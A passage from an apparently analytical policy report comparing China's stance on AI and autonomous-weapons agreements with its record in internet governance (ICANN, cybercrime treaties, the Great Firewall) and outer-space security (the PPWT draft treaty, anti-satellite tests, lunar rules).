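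In November 2026, states at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Newsday, 2026). Ninety-eight states had supported a legally binding agreement at the conference's mid-point, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed opening negotiations. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the limited result. The conference works by consensus, so China at least didn't block the outcome. It is impossible to tell whether China would have accepted more, because it had no need to object if other powers were doing so.

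### What China's choices have in common

Whether an agreement is legally binding explains very little about whether China joined it. China accepted some voluntary texts and declined others, including the Seoul Blueprint, which it would have had no reason to turn down if its main fear were legal obligation. The one binding treaty in the table was never open to China through the ordinary process, and China did sign WAICO's founding agreement, which is binding but requires little.

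Intrusiveness can't explain the choices either if it means inspections, because none of these texts provides for them. A looser sense of intrusiveness explains them better. China tends to sign texts that contain general principles and to hold back when governments start working out what those principles require. This pattern fits the two rounds of summits, from Bletchley to Seoul on civilian AI and from The Hague to Seoul on military AI, as well as the abstentions on autonomous weapons and nuclear command systems. The Lima statement is an exception because it was specific, though very narrow.

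China seems to find a text easier to accept when it comes from the UN, but the forum matters less than Chinese officials suggest. They consistently ask for the UN to take the lead, and China has supported most of the UN texts in the table. Yet it abstained on two of them and endorsed four summit declarations outside the UN.

Two American texts offer the easiest test of whether authorship affects China's decision to join. In November 2023 the United States announced that 30 countries had joined its Political Declaration on military AI, and DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* (2023) noted that China and Russia had not. Within five months, however, China was co-sponsoring the American resolution at the UN, so American authorship alone evidently didn't deter it. But the two texts also differed in forum and subject, as the UN resolution covered civilian AI and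 excluded military uses.

An agreement's subject is probably the best single predictor of whether China will join it. Apart from the Seoul statement and the European convention, everything China declined or abstained on concerned weapons. It has accepted some military texts, but these called for discussion or, in the nuclear case, for something it was probably doing already. No single explanation is certain, because there are few texts and their subject, forum and level of detail often vary together. Still, the record suggests that China avoids detailed limits on what its armed forces may do with AI. China has also joined many agreements, which is evidence against the broader claim that it prefers national control to international agreement.

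### American decisions on the same texts

Other countries also avoid detailed limits on military AI. In 2023 and 2024, the United States accepted several texts that China didn't, including the Seoul statement, the Seoul Blueprint and the first resolution on autonomous weapons. Since the start of 2025, the United States hasn't accepted any text in the table that China declined. It has written new declarations for its partners, such as the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, but China was never likely to sign them.

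Most of the change was on the American side. The United States voted for the resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats feared a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, had already rejected centralized international control of AI at the UN Security Council that September. These arguments for national control are more explicit than any China gave for its own decisions on these texts. Even in 2024, when the United States was still voting for the resolutions on autonomous weapons, it strongly opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch.

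American refusals also make Chinese support harder to interpret. China can endorse a UN process and win credit with developing countries while expecting American opposition to keep the process weak. The Paris statement and the resolution on military AI would therefore be poor tests of China's intentions even if both had asked for more. When both countries refuse, as at A Coruña, the refusal is better evidence of how major military powers behave than of Chinese ideas of sovereignty.

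## What has China sought in internet governance?

China makes many of the same arguments about AI that it has made about the internet for more than twenty years. It has wanted governments, preferably through the UN, to make the international rules, and other countries to stay out of how it runs its own networks. China has largely achieved the second aim through its own laws and filters. On the first, it has won favourable wording, a UN cybercrime treaty and a permanent UN forum, but it has never brought internet names and addresses under UN control.

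### The dispute over names and addresses

When someone types a web address, the domain name system translates the name into the number of a particular computer. At the top of this system is the root, a short master list of who runs .com, .cn and every other ending. In 1998 the US Commerce Department contracted ICANN, a private non-profit corporation in California, to manage the root. Other governments could advise ICANN but couldn't overrule it. Engineers wrote most of the internet's technical standards in voluntary bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force.

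Creemers (2020), in *China's conception of cyber sovereignty*, finds that China objected to ICANN both because it was too close to the US government and because it gave governments in general too little power. In theory, Washington could have used its contract to get .cn removed from the root, which would have made many Chinese websites hard to reach. There is no sign that it planned to, but Chinese officials didn't want to depend on American restraint.

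China also had narrower complaints, that Taiwan's government took part in ICANN on the same footing as other governments and that ICANN was slow to allow domain names in Chinese characters. The Chinese government boycotted ICANN's conferences from 2001 to 2009, although Chinese engineers and industry bodies still attended. It also set up its own system for Chinese-character names, which remained compatible with the global one.

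The two sides then made a deal. ICANN agreed to call Taiwan "Chinese Taipei", to introduce domain endings in non-Western scripts sooner, and to let China's domain registry manage those in Chinese. In return, Beijing sent an official to ICANN's government advisory committee. China objects to this kind of body in principle, but it took part once ICANN had met its practical demands.

### The UN summits of 2003 and 2005

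The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Before the Geneva meeting, the head of the Chinese delegation complained that internet governance was "monopolized by one state and one corporation", as Johannes Thumfart recounts in a chapter of Jiang and Belli (2024), *State-centric Formations of Digital Sovereignty*. In March 2005 China's UN ambassador said that public policy questions about the internet "should be solved jointly by the sovereign states in the UN framework". That quotation comes from *Keep the Internet Free of the United Nations*, a paper by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that strongly opposed the idea.

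China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, Pakistan, India and Brazil wanted governments to control the internet through the UN, while the United States wanted to keep ICANN. The European Union first supported more government control, then changed sides under American diplomatic pressure. India and Brazil are democracies, so opposition to ICANN's contract with the US government was not limited to authoritarian states.

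China's camp secured this sentence in the final agreement, the Tunis Agenda: "Policy authority for Internet-related public policy issues is the sovereign right of States." The United States could accept it because the agreement left ICANN in place. A draft published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also defines internet governance as the work of governments, companies and civil society "in their respective roles". The summit created one new body, the Internet Governance Forum, as a place for discussion. The forum had no oversight function and replaced no existing organization, according to a summary by Urenio Watch (2005).

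China's official papers still call for a "multilateral, democratic and transparent" system of internet governance, a phrase that goes back to the Geneva summit. They often leave out the words that governments added in Geneva, "with the full involvement of governments, the private sector, civil society and international organizations" (as quoted by the publisher Tudor Rose).

The Forum disappointed China, which called for its closure in 2009 (CircleID, *China Calls for an End to the Internet Governance Forum*, 2009). The UN renewed the Forum instead, and the General Assembly made it permanent in December 2025.

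The US government's contract with ICANN ended in 2016, which removed one of China's main complaints. But ICANN is still an American corporation, and Creemers reports a lingering fear that the US government could order it to limit its services to China. In a 2019 submission to the UN, China still called for the institutions that manage key internet resources to be "truly independent of any state's control".

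### The Great Firewall and the rules on data

At home, China uses cyber sovereignty to justify controlling what enters its networks and what data leaves them. John Lee describes China's cyberspace diplomacy as the foreign policy counterpart to these domestic measures. If other governments accept that each state may regulate its own networks as it likes, they have less reason to object to Chinese censorship.

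The Great Firewall is a filtering system at the gateways between China's networks and the rest of the world. When a user tries to open a blocked site, the filters can return a false address, block traffic to the real one, or break the connection when they detect a forbidden name. They also interfere with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide the site a user is visiting. According to Creemers, some commercial VPNs work less well around major national celebrations.

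The authorities built the first version of the filtering system in the late 1990s. Thumfart, in Jiang and Belli, describes the 1999 campaign against Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that organized through foreign websites, as a major reason the system grew. The filters later blocked material on Tibetan and Uyghur causes and the June 1989 crackdown, as well as critical foreign media and pornography.

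The Firewall blocks foreign websites, and Chinese law keeps foreign companies out of much of the market. Regulators barred foreign participation in online news and publishing, among other activities, and required licences for the rest. Google closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after it discovered state-backed hacking of its user data. That June, the government declared in a white paper on the internet that everyone on Chinese territory must obey Chinese internet law. Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which were easier for the Party to supervise, came to dominate the market.

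The rules on data came later. The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, requires operators of critical systems such as power, finance and transport to store personal information and "important data" in China. The law didn't define "important data", and forty foreign business groups asked for changes without success. China added a data security law and a personal information law in 2021.

Regulators relaxed some of the rules in March 2024, mainly for companies that send small amounts of ordinary personal data abroad. But Cong (2024), in *The Spatial Expansion of China's Digital Sovereignty*, finds that China increasingly regulates data beyond its borders.

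### The codes of conduct and Xi's four principles

In September 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN General Assembly a draft International Code of Conduct for Information Security, a set of voluntary norms. States would promise not to use information technology for "hostile activities or acts of aggression", which many governments could accept. States would also cooperate to curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment".

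The last clause was the main problem for Western governments. Read broadly, it could oblige Sweden to act against a Swedish website on which Uyghur exiles criticize Beijing. Much of the code's language came from a 2009 agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security group that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states. All six members of the group submitted a slightly revised code in 2015. The General Assembly never voted on either version.

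China's State Council Information Office gives the codes more credit, describing the UN's framework for responsible state behaviour as "based on" them in its 2025 arms control white paper. China influenced the framework, which partly overlaps with the codes, but did not get its code adopted. UN experts recognized sovereignty in cyberspace in their 2013 and 2015 reports, and in the second they asked states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure. But in the 2015 report they also asked states to respect human rights online, and they did not adopt the clause on the "spiritual and cultural environment".

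The most direct attempt to change who controls internet names and addresses came in December 2012, when governments met in Dubai to revise the ITU's telecommunications treaty. China, Russia and several Arab states supported a proposal to give governments equal rights to manage internet names, numbers and addresses, but withdrew it after strong opposition. Eighty-nine states, including China, signed a weaker treaty, while fifty-five, including the United States and most of Europe, did not. China's side had a majority of the states present but could not get the countries that hosted most of the internet's main institutions to accept the treaty.

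In *A historical explanation of Chinese cybersovereignty*, Tai and Zhu (2022) count this as China's one failed attempt at institutional reform and find no major one since. They doubt that an overhaul would serve China's interests, because Chinese companies do well under the present system and increasingly help write its technical standards.

In December 2015, at the World Internet Conference, an annual event that China hosts in Wuzhen, Xi Jinping proposed four principles for internet governance: respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. These are broad enough to support very different policies. Chinese officials could cite "openness" to oppose American export controls and "good order" to justify blocking a website.

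Use of the slogan seems to have peaked soon afterwards. Tai and Zhu counted 44 mentions of "cyber sovereignty" in the print edition of People's Daily in 2016 but only 13 in 2019. Chinese diplomats had begun to put more emphasis on data security, where they had more concrete proposals.

### Why China rejected one cybercrime treaty and backed another

The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, a binding treaty that opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires countries to criminalize acts such as hacking and online fraud and to help each other collect evidence. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States and Japan, but China has not.

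China objects to the treaty partly because a European organization drafted it without China, and other countries can join only by invitation. This resembles China's complaint about AI rules made by "certain country blocs".

The more specific objection is to Article 32, which allows police in one member country to obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, provided that someone with the legal authority to disclose the data agrees. If China were a member, German police investigating a fraud could get records stored in Shanghai from a company entitled to release them, and the Chinese government might never know. *China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (2021), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes obtaining data in other states "through companies or individuals without other States' permission". This position would rule out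 what Article 32 allows, and it also conflicts with the American CLOUD Act, which requires US companies to hand over data for investigations even if they store it abroad.

Russia proposed a UN treaty as an alternative. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting it, and China voted in favour. The United States and the EU voted against, partly because they feared that authoritarian governments would use it to criminalize speech. During the negotiations China proposed making it a crime to spread false information that could cause serious social disorder, but the other governments left this out.

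The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and many European countries, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

The UN convention covers many of the same crimes as the Budapest one, but has no equivalent of the rule that lets police obtain evidence abroad without going through the foreign government. Under the UN treaty, the German police in the earlier example would send a request to the Chinese authorities, who would collect the evidence themselves or give a reason for refusing. The convention's article on protecting sovereignty also bars a state from exercising its jurisdiction on another's territory.

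Members still have to preserve electronic evidence and help with foreign investigations of serious crimes, not only cybercrimes. Human rights groups worry that governments will use these powers to pursue critics abroad. The final text does let a country refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions.

China's position on the two conventions is fairly consistent. It accepted a binding treaty that requires foreign investigators to go through Chinese officials, and rejected one that sometimes lets them bypass those officials. Its acceptance of the cybercrime convention is stronger evidence than its signing of the WAICO agreement against the claim that China avoids international agreements, because the convention requires much more of its members.

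### Why China is wary of applying the law of armed conflict online

China accepts that some international law applies in cyberspace. The government white paper *China's Law-Based Cyberspace Governance in the New Era*, published by China Daily, lists the principles of equal sovereignty, peaceful settlement of disputes, non-use of force and non-interference. China is much more hesitant about the law of armed conflict and about *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may use force, including in self-defence.

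In the 2021 paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks states to apply the laws on when they may use force and how they must fight "with prudence", and to avoid turning cyberspace into a battlefield. China argues that detailed rules for cyber war would make such a war seem normal. Treating a cyber attack as an armed attack is also dangerous because the victim may claim a right to respond with missiles, even though it can be hard to know who was responsible. Outside analysts often add that China doesn't want to endorse rules that might justify an American military response.

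The argument is stronger for *jus ad bellum*, the law on when states may use force, than for the law of armed conflict. The Red Cross has long replied that limiting how people fight does not mean approving of the fighting. Once two countries are at war, the law of armed conflict protects a hospital's computers from cyber attacks only if it covers such attacks. China opposes damage to other countries' critical infrastructure in general, but that broad norm doesn't specify what a military commander may do once a war has begun.

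UN experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, partly because of this dispute over humanitarian law. In 2021 a new group, which included a Chinese expert, agreed that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and that mentioning it doesn't legitimize conflict. So China could accept the principle when the text included its main reservation. The 2025 white paper still calls China's approach "prudent".

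China favors new international law for the internet. In China Daily's *International strategy of cooperation on cyberspace* (2017), the government supports "universally accepted" rules made at the UN. In 2021, the Foreign Ministry went further and called for new legal instruments designed for information technology, suggesting cyber terrorism as a possible subject. Some Western governments suspect that a long negotiation over new law would weaken existing law.

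China also made a cyber agreement outside the UN in 2015, when Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The commitment was voluntary and had no formal verification, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

### The permanent UN forum and China's wider support

For years, UN talks on cyber security took place in small groups of selected experts. In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to every member state. China voted for it, and the General Assembly approved it by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. In 2024 China Brief described the UN as still divided between the Russian-backed group and the American-backed experts. Governments have since agreed on a single successor.

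That successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first plenary meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) calls it the first permanent UN platform for talks on how states use information technology. China used the meeting to present its new principle of digital sovereignty. The Mechanism gives China much of what it wanted, since it belongs to the UN, is open to all states and leaves decisions to governments. However, it works by consensus, so China can't use a majority to impose a rule on the United States or Europe.

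China has also built support outside the UN. According to China Brief, Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates joined a 2017 digital economy initiative that included respect for cyber sovereignty, and fourteen African countries joined a similar one in 2021. Indonesian and Chinese cyber security agencies also reached an agreement in 2017 that emphasized cyber sovereignty and led to joint training, according to a researcher at the human rights group ARTICLE 19 interviewed in Global Voices' *How China’s model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (2025). The researcher argues that this helped make Chinese surveillance practices seem normal in Indonesia.

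These agreements don't prove that the signatories want a Chinese-style internet. Basu finds that information controls are spreading in both democracies and authoritarian states, mainly for domestic reasons, and that China's cyber diplomacy hasn't fully won over developing countries. Many of them accept Chinese equipment and training while valuing human rights safeguards.

### Anti-colonial and authoritarian explanations

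*A Chinese Precursor to the Digital Sovereignty Debate* (Cong Wanshu and Johannes Thumfart, 2022) traces China's position partly to anti-colonial thought. At UNESCO in the 1970s and early 1980s, countries such as India, Cuba and Tunisia complained that news and culture flowed only from rich countries to poor ones. They asked for "cultural sovereignty", meaning a right to limit that flow.

Chinese scholars applied the idea to the internet in the 1990s. Thumfart's later chapter quotes a 1998 essay by Gong Wenxiang of Peking University, who recalled the Opium War and argued that the free flow of information served Western "information superpowers". Gong wanted "information sovereignty" to include a right to develop and spread national culture. Officials at the time were less interested in theory and promoted the internet mainly as a source of growth, so it is hard to show how much these essays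 influenced policy.

Tai and Zhu trace cyber sovereignty back even further, to a habit that predates the People's Republic. In their view, Chinese politicians have invoked sovereignty in one policy area after another, partly to justify state authority. They see this as more a Chinese phenomenon than an authoritarian one, though they accept that an authoritarian government can use it for its own ends.

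Other scholars see political control as China's main goal. In *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda*, McKune and Ahmed (2018) argue that China seeks "absolute control over the digital experience of its population". Wang (2020) similarly sees cyber sovereignty as a new name for an old policy of protecting social stability and the regime's legitimacy.

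The authoritarian explanation better fits what China blocks, such as Chinese-language pages about June 1989, which threaten the Party's reputation but aren't a form of colonial rule. The anti-colonial explanation better fits China's appeals to developing countries and the dispute over ICANN, in which democracies took China's side. Yang's *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty* analysed official documents and media reports about the conference and found that China uses language suited to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group made up mostly of former colonies.

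The two explanations are also compatible, since a Chinese official can sincerely resent American dominance of the internet and use that resentment to defend censorship. The UNESCO commission that developed the idea of cultural sovereignty warned in 1980 that governments could abuse it to justify violating human rights.

### Rhetoric and practice

Creemers separates the right that China claims over its networks from the capabilities that make the right effective, a distinction similar to the one between AI sovereignty and sovereign AI. China has kept servers and data within its borders, replaced foreign technology with Chinese products, and invested in its own industry. Creemers considers the policy mainly defensive and finds that Chinese officials compromise more in practice than their speeches suggest.

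For example, draft domain-name rules in 2016 would have required websites hosted in China to use a Chinese registration provider. Many people read the draft as making every foreign website illegal, and regulators dropped the requirement. Banking regulators withdrew rules favouring "secure and controllable" technology after American officials protested and Chinese banks quietly lobbied against having to buy inferior products.

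The government also continued to use Windows despite years of worry about American software. In 2014 a Party journal estimated that 95.6% of the operating systems in the country were foreign. In 2017 Ni Guangnan, a prominent engineer, wanted to exclude a special government edition of Windows from official procurement. Wang Jun, an engineer at a state-approved security evaluator, replied that switching would be expensive and that a Chinese system wouldn't necessarily be safer. Microsoft had developed the edition with a Chinese state-owned company, which had its own interest in the government buying it.

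China's actions abroad have sometimes broken its own principles. In 2015 a tool that researchers named the "Great Cannon" flooded GitHub, an American site for software developers, with traffic. It allegedly used the Firewall's infrastructure. In 2024 American security agencies accused a Chinese state-backed group, Volt Typhoon, of hiding inside the networks of American energy, water and transport systems so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denied the accusation. If the accusation is true, China was preparing to attack the kind of infrastructure it had asked other states to leave alone.

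## What has China sought in outer-space security?

No country can own any part of outer space, so China can't claim sovereignty there as it does over networks on its own soil. Instead, it has spent more than twenty years seeking a binding treaty to keep weapons out of orbit. But China voted against a 2022 UN resolution that called on countries not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which it already has. It does appeal to sovereignty when foreign satellites send television or internet signals to people on the ground.

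### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft space treaty to the UN in June 1966, and the General Assembly approved an agreed text that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. The government in Beijing did not yet hold China's UN seat and took no part in the drafting. It joined the treaty in 1983, according to *China's Position on International Space Law*, an American study by Exovera.

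Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means. A foreign satellite can therefore pass over Beijing without the permission that a foreign aircraft would need. On this basis, governments have photographed one another's military bases from orbit for decades.

States keep authority over what they launch. Chinese law applies inside China's Tiangong space station, though not to the orbit it travels through. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, each state is responsible for what its companies do in space and must authorize and supervise those activities. Article IX requires states to show "due regard" for one another's interests, and to consult beforehand if they expect an activity to interfere harmfully with other countries' use of space.

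Article IV of the treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from the Moon. But NTI's *PAROS Treaty* explains that existing treaties don't stop a state from putting other kinds of weapon in space. A satellite armed with a laser or an ordinary missile would be legal.

### The Chinese-Russian draft treaty, article by article

China and Russia want to close this gap with the PPWT, their draft treaty against placing weapons in outer space. Liu, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official, traces the draft in the presentation *PPWT* to a paper that several countries submitted in 2002. In 2008, China and Russia submitted the full text to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, so any member can block the treaty. Their revised version, the Conference on Disarmament document *Draft Treaty on the Prevention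 of the Placement of Weapons* (2014), has thirteen articles.

Article I defines a weapon in outer space as an object there "produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt things in space, in the air or on the ground, or to harm people. The object must orbit the Earth at least once, follow part of an orbit before leaving it, or stay in space permanently. A missile that rises from the ground, hits a satellite and falls back doesn't meet this definition.

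Article II contains the main bans. Parties may not place weapons in space, use or threaten force against one another's space objects, or help anyone else to do so. "Force" means an action intended to damage an object that another state controls, so a country that shoots down its own satellite isn't using force.

Articles III and IV preserve peaceful uses of space and the right of self-defence. If attacked by another country, China could argue that this right allowed it to destroy the attacker's satellites.

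Article V covers verification very briefly. The parties "recognize the need for measures to verify compliance" and may agree on them later in a separate protocol. Until then, they could exchange information voluntarily, but no party would have to open a launch site or a satellite to inspectors.

Under Articles VI and VII of the draft treaty, a state that suspects another of a violation can ask for an explanation, then for consultations, and then take its evidence to the treaty's executive organization. That body can call a meeting of the parties, which may decide that a state has broken the treaty. This is a concession from a government that dislikes outside judgment, although the draft leaves the voting rules to another protocol. If the dispute continues, the organization can refer it to the General Assembly, which can only recommend action, or to the Security Council, where China has a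 veto.

The remaining articles are mostly procedural, but two affect how much China would risk. Under Article X, the treaty needs twenty ratifications to take effect, including those of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so it would not bind China unless the United States also ratified it. Article XII lets a party withdraw on six months' notice, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause.

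The table applies the 2014 text to some likely cases.

| Case | Position under the PPWT |
|---|---|
| Putting a missile interceptor or an attack laser in orbit | Banned |
| Firing a ground-based missile at another party's satellite | Banned, except perhaps in self-defence |
| Building and storing such missiles | Allowed |
| Testing one on the country's own satellite | Allowed |
| Launching a repair satellite that could also grab a rival's satellite | Allowed, unless its owner built or converted it to do harm |
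| Jamming a satellite's signals from the ground | Unclear, because "force" requires an intention to damage |

### American objections and the replies

The United States has opposed the draft treaty under presidents of both parties. It sent the Conference on Disarmament a written critique of the first version, *Analysis of a Draft Treaty on Prevention of the Placement of Weapons*. It gave a preliminary assessment of the second version on the day China and Russia introduced it, according to Gandenberger's *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space*. In 2018 an American official called the effort "hollow and hypocritical", according to AFP's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty* (2018).

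The main complaint about the draft treaty is about ground-based weapons. Ari's *Race for Space Law* reports that an American representative called the draft "fundamentally flawed" because it doesn't limit the development, testing or stockpiling of weapons on Earth that can hit satellites. The representative also objected that a state could disguise a weapon as a commercial spacecraft. Critics added that the draft has no means of verification. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* found that the revised draft still didn't solve the problem of ground-based weapons.

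China and Russia answered questions about the draft treaty in a 2009 working paper and then revised it. The strongest reply on ground-based weapons is Article II, which bans attacks on other parties' satellites wherever the attack comes from. A country could own anti-satellite missiles but not fire them at those satellites. This would do little to reassure American military planners, because the missiles would be ready on the first day of a war and the ban would depend entirely on trust.

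China and Russia have a better case on verification. Inspectors would probably have to examine a satellite before launch to confirm that it is unarmed, and few governments would show a rival their spy satellites. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit without requiring satellite inspections. Still, the PPWT would be harder to check than a nuclear ban, because it defines a weapon by its purpose and many spacecraft have more than one use.

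Close manoeuvres between spacecraft can be practice for repairing a satellite or for attacking one, and an observer on the ground may not be able to tell which. In March 2025, after five Chinese spacecraft manoeuvred close to one another, American officials said that China was practising "dogfighting" in space. Raju and Su (2026) consider the word inaccurate in *Seeking Stability in Outer Space*, a paper from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, since there was no combat and no opponent.

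American objections were also partly self-interested. When China and Russia submitted the first draft in February 2008, the Pentagon was about to shoot down a failing American satellite, saying that its fuel was a danger to people on the ground. The Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons* doubted this explanation and pointed out that the draft would not have prohibited the shootdown or similar tests by Russia or China. Washington later criticized the draft for this gap, although it had gone ahead with the shootdown.

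### The 2007 test and the 2022 vote

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites, 865 kilometres up, with a missile fired from the ground. The collision produced 3,533 pieces of debris large enough to track, and 2,535 of them were still in orbit in February 2025, according to figures Richard quotes in *China, International Law, and Outer Space*. American interceptions produced 285 pieces in 1985 and 175 in 2008. Debris from the Chinese test can take decades to fall because the air at that altitude is so thin. In 2021 the International Space Station had to move to avoid some of it.

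China did not warn or consult other countries first. Richard, an American critic of Chinese legal policy, finds this hard to reconcile with Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. But Richard notes that no government accused China of violating the article, and that other states hadn't consulted anyone before creating debris either.

China joined Russia in submitting the PPWT thirteen months after the test. China had been promoting such a treaty since at least 2002, so it probably wanted to keep weapons out of orbit for reasons other than protecting its new missile. It also seems to have been careful not to give up that missile, since the draft would have allowed both the missile and the test.

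The 2022 General Assembly resolution urged countries to promise not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites. The United States, which had made that promise in April, sponsored the resolution, and China voted against it. Raju and Su report that 37 countries had made the pledge by early 2026.

A Chinese ambassador had already criticized the American pledge because it did "not mention development, production, deployment, or use of such weapons". The description is fair, but much of the criticism also applies to China's own draft treaty, the PPWT. It would ban the use of ground-based missiles against other parties' satellites but allow countries to develop, produce and deploy them.

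Raju and Su aren't sure that China opposes a test ban in principle. It might accept one that covered development and deployment, included weapons already in orbit, or was legally binding. They also doubt that China would gain anything from another destructive test, because the 2007 test already showed what its missile could do and new debris would endanger its own satellites. If they are right, China would have given up very little by joining the pledge, and its refusal had more to do with who was proposing the rule and in what form. China may also have wanted to keep the option of testing.

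China was similarly cautious in October 2024, when American officials were accusing Russia of developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. A General Assembly resolution repeated the existing ban on such weapons in orbit and urged states not to develop them. China abstained without giving a reason. A nuclear explosion in orbit would badly damage China's own satellites, so it more plausibly abstained to avoid embarrassing Russia than out of any interest in the weapon.

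### Work in UN groups up to 2026

China has put more effort into UN groups that might lead to a treaty. In its 2025 arms control white paper, China's State Council Information Office says China helped set up two groups of government experts on preventing an arms race in space, in 2017 and 2022. In a working paper, China's nominee to the second group raised the issue of commercial satellites in wartime, including whether a country stops being neutral if one of its companies helps one side.

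Britain started a rival process in 2020 with a resolution on "responsible behaviours" in space. The idea was to agree on conduct, such as keeping a safe distance from other countries' satellites, because governments couldn't agree on which weapons to limit. A working group open to all UN members discussed this approach in 2022 and 2023 but reached no consensus.

China called the British approach "over-simplified and subjective" and warned that it could become a political tool. China still took part, and proposed some norms of its own in January 2023. A new working group is meeting from 2025 to 2028. In December 2025 South Korea's representative welcomed the group's progress but warned that binding agreements alone "do not guarantee security", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

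China has also resisted discussing how the law of armed conflict applies in space, as it has in cyberspace. It argued that the earlier working group was the wrong forum for this, and that governments don't agree on what counts as an "attack" or a "weapon" in space. Some Chinese experts told Raju and Su that China objects because it wants to settle how the law would apply before accepting that it does.

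### Why China prefers a treaty here

China's government argues that an arms race is the "gravest and most fundamental threat" to security in space, and that a legally binding agreement is "the fundamental solution". A treaty would set the same written duties for every party, whereas a norm of responsible behaviour depends on who judges what is responsible. Beijing fears that if a Chinese and an American satellite each approached the other country's spacecraft to take pictures, Western governments would call the Chinese approach irresponsible and the American one routine, without having to show that either broke a law.

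The PPWT would also suit China's military position. China has long worried that American missile defences could weaken its nuclear deterrent. If the United States struck first and destroyed most of China's missiles, interceptors might stop the few left. The American "Golden Dome" programme, announced in 2025, is supposed to include interceptors in orbit. The PPWT would ban these because they are space objects built to destroy other objects. China could keep its ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which threaten the satellites that American forces rely on for communication and navigation.

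A voluntary test ban, by contrast, would restrict a weapon that China has and do nothing about interceptors in orbit. It would also apply as soon as China accepted it, while the treaty can't take effect without the United States.

These facts suggest that China may be proposing the PPWT partly to win credit from other governments, knowing that Washington will block it. The draft has won some support, including Algeria's endorsement at the UN in December 2025. But China also has good reason to want the treaty to succeed, because it would benefit from one that stopped orbital interceptors. Nobody can test whether China is sincere about verification unless the United States agrees to negotiate.

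China does accept some voluntary rules for space. It supports the UN's guidelines on keeping space usable in the long term, and Raju and Su conclude that it would consider other behavioural measures if they were objective and led towards a treaty. It prefers binding law most strongly when the rules concern weapons and the alternative is a Western text.

### The Moon

The 1979 Moon Agreement would have gone furthest in putting space under international control. It calls the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and provides for an international regime to govern mining. China, the United States and Russia did not join. Exovera attributes China's refusal to a wish to keep control of its own lunar activities. Since the other two major space powers also stayed out, this view of sovereignty seems to be common among countries that expect to reach the Moon rather than particular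 to China.

Without that agreement, the law on lunar mining is unclear. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon, but lawyers disagree about whether a company may own the ice or metal it digs up. The United States passed a law in 2015 giving its companies ownership of what they extract. In 2020 it launched the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for civil exploration which state that extracting resources complies with the treaty. Fifty-three countries had signed by January 2025.

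China calls the Artemis Accords unilateral and exclusive. It particularly opposes their "safety zones", areas around a lunar base or mine where others are expected to coordinate before they approach. A safety zone isn't legally a territorial claim, but a large zone around the best ice deposit could have a similar effect. China wants the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space to make the rules instead.

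China is building its own coalition around the International Lunar Research Station, which it leads with Russia. In May 2025 a Chinese ambassador said 17 governments and more than 50 research institutions had joined. Ari argues that China shapes lunar rules through such projects, whereas the United States relies on laws and written principles. If a dozen countries place equipment at a Chinese-run base, its working practices may become normal for them without a UN vote.

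### From satellite television to satellite internet

Governments argued about sovereignty and satellites long before Starlink. In the 1970s many feared that foreign broadcasters would soon beam television directly into people's homes. In December 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted principles that in effect required prior consent. A state planning such a service had to notify and consult the countries meant to receive it, and could start broadcasting only on the basis of an agreement with them. The United States and much of Western Europe voted against the principles, citing the free flow of information, and the principles never became a treaty.

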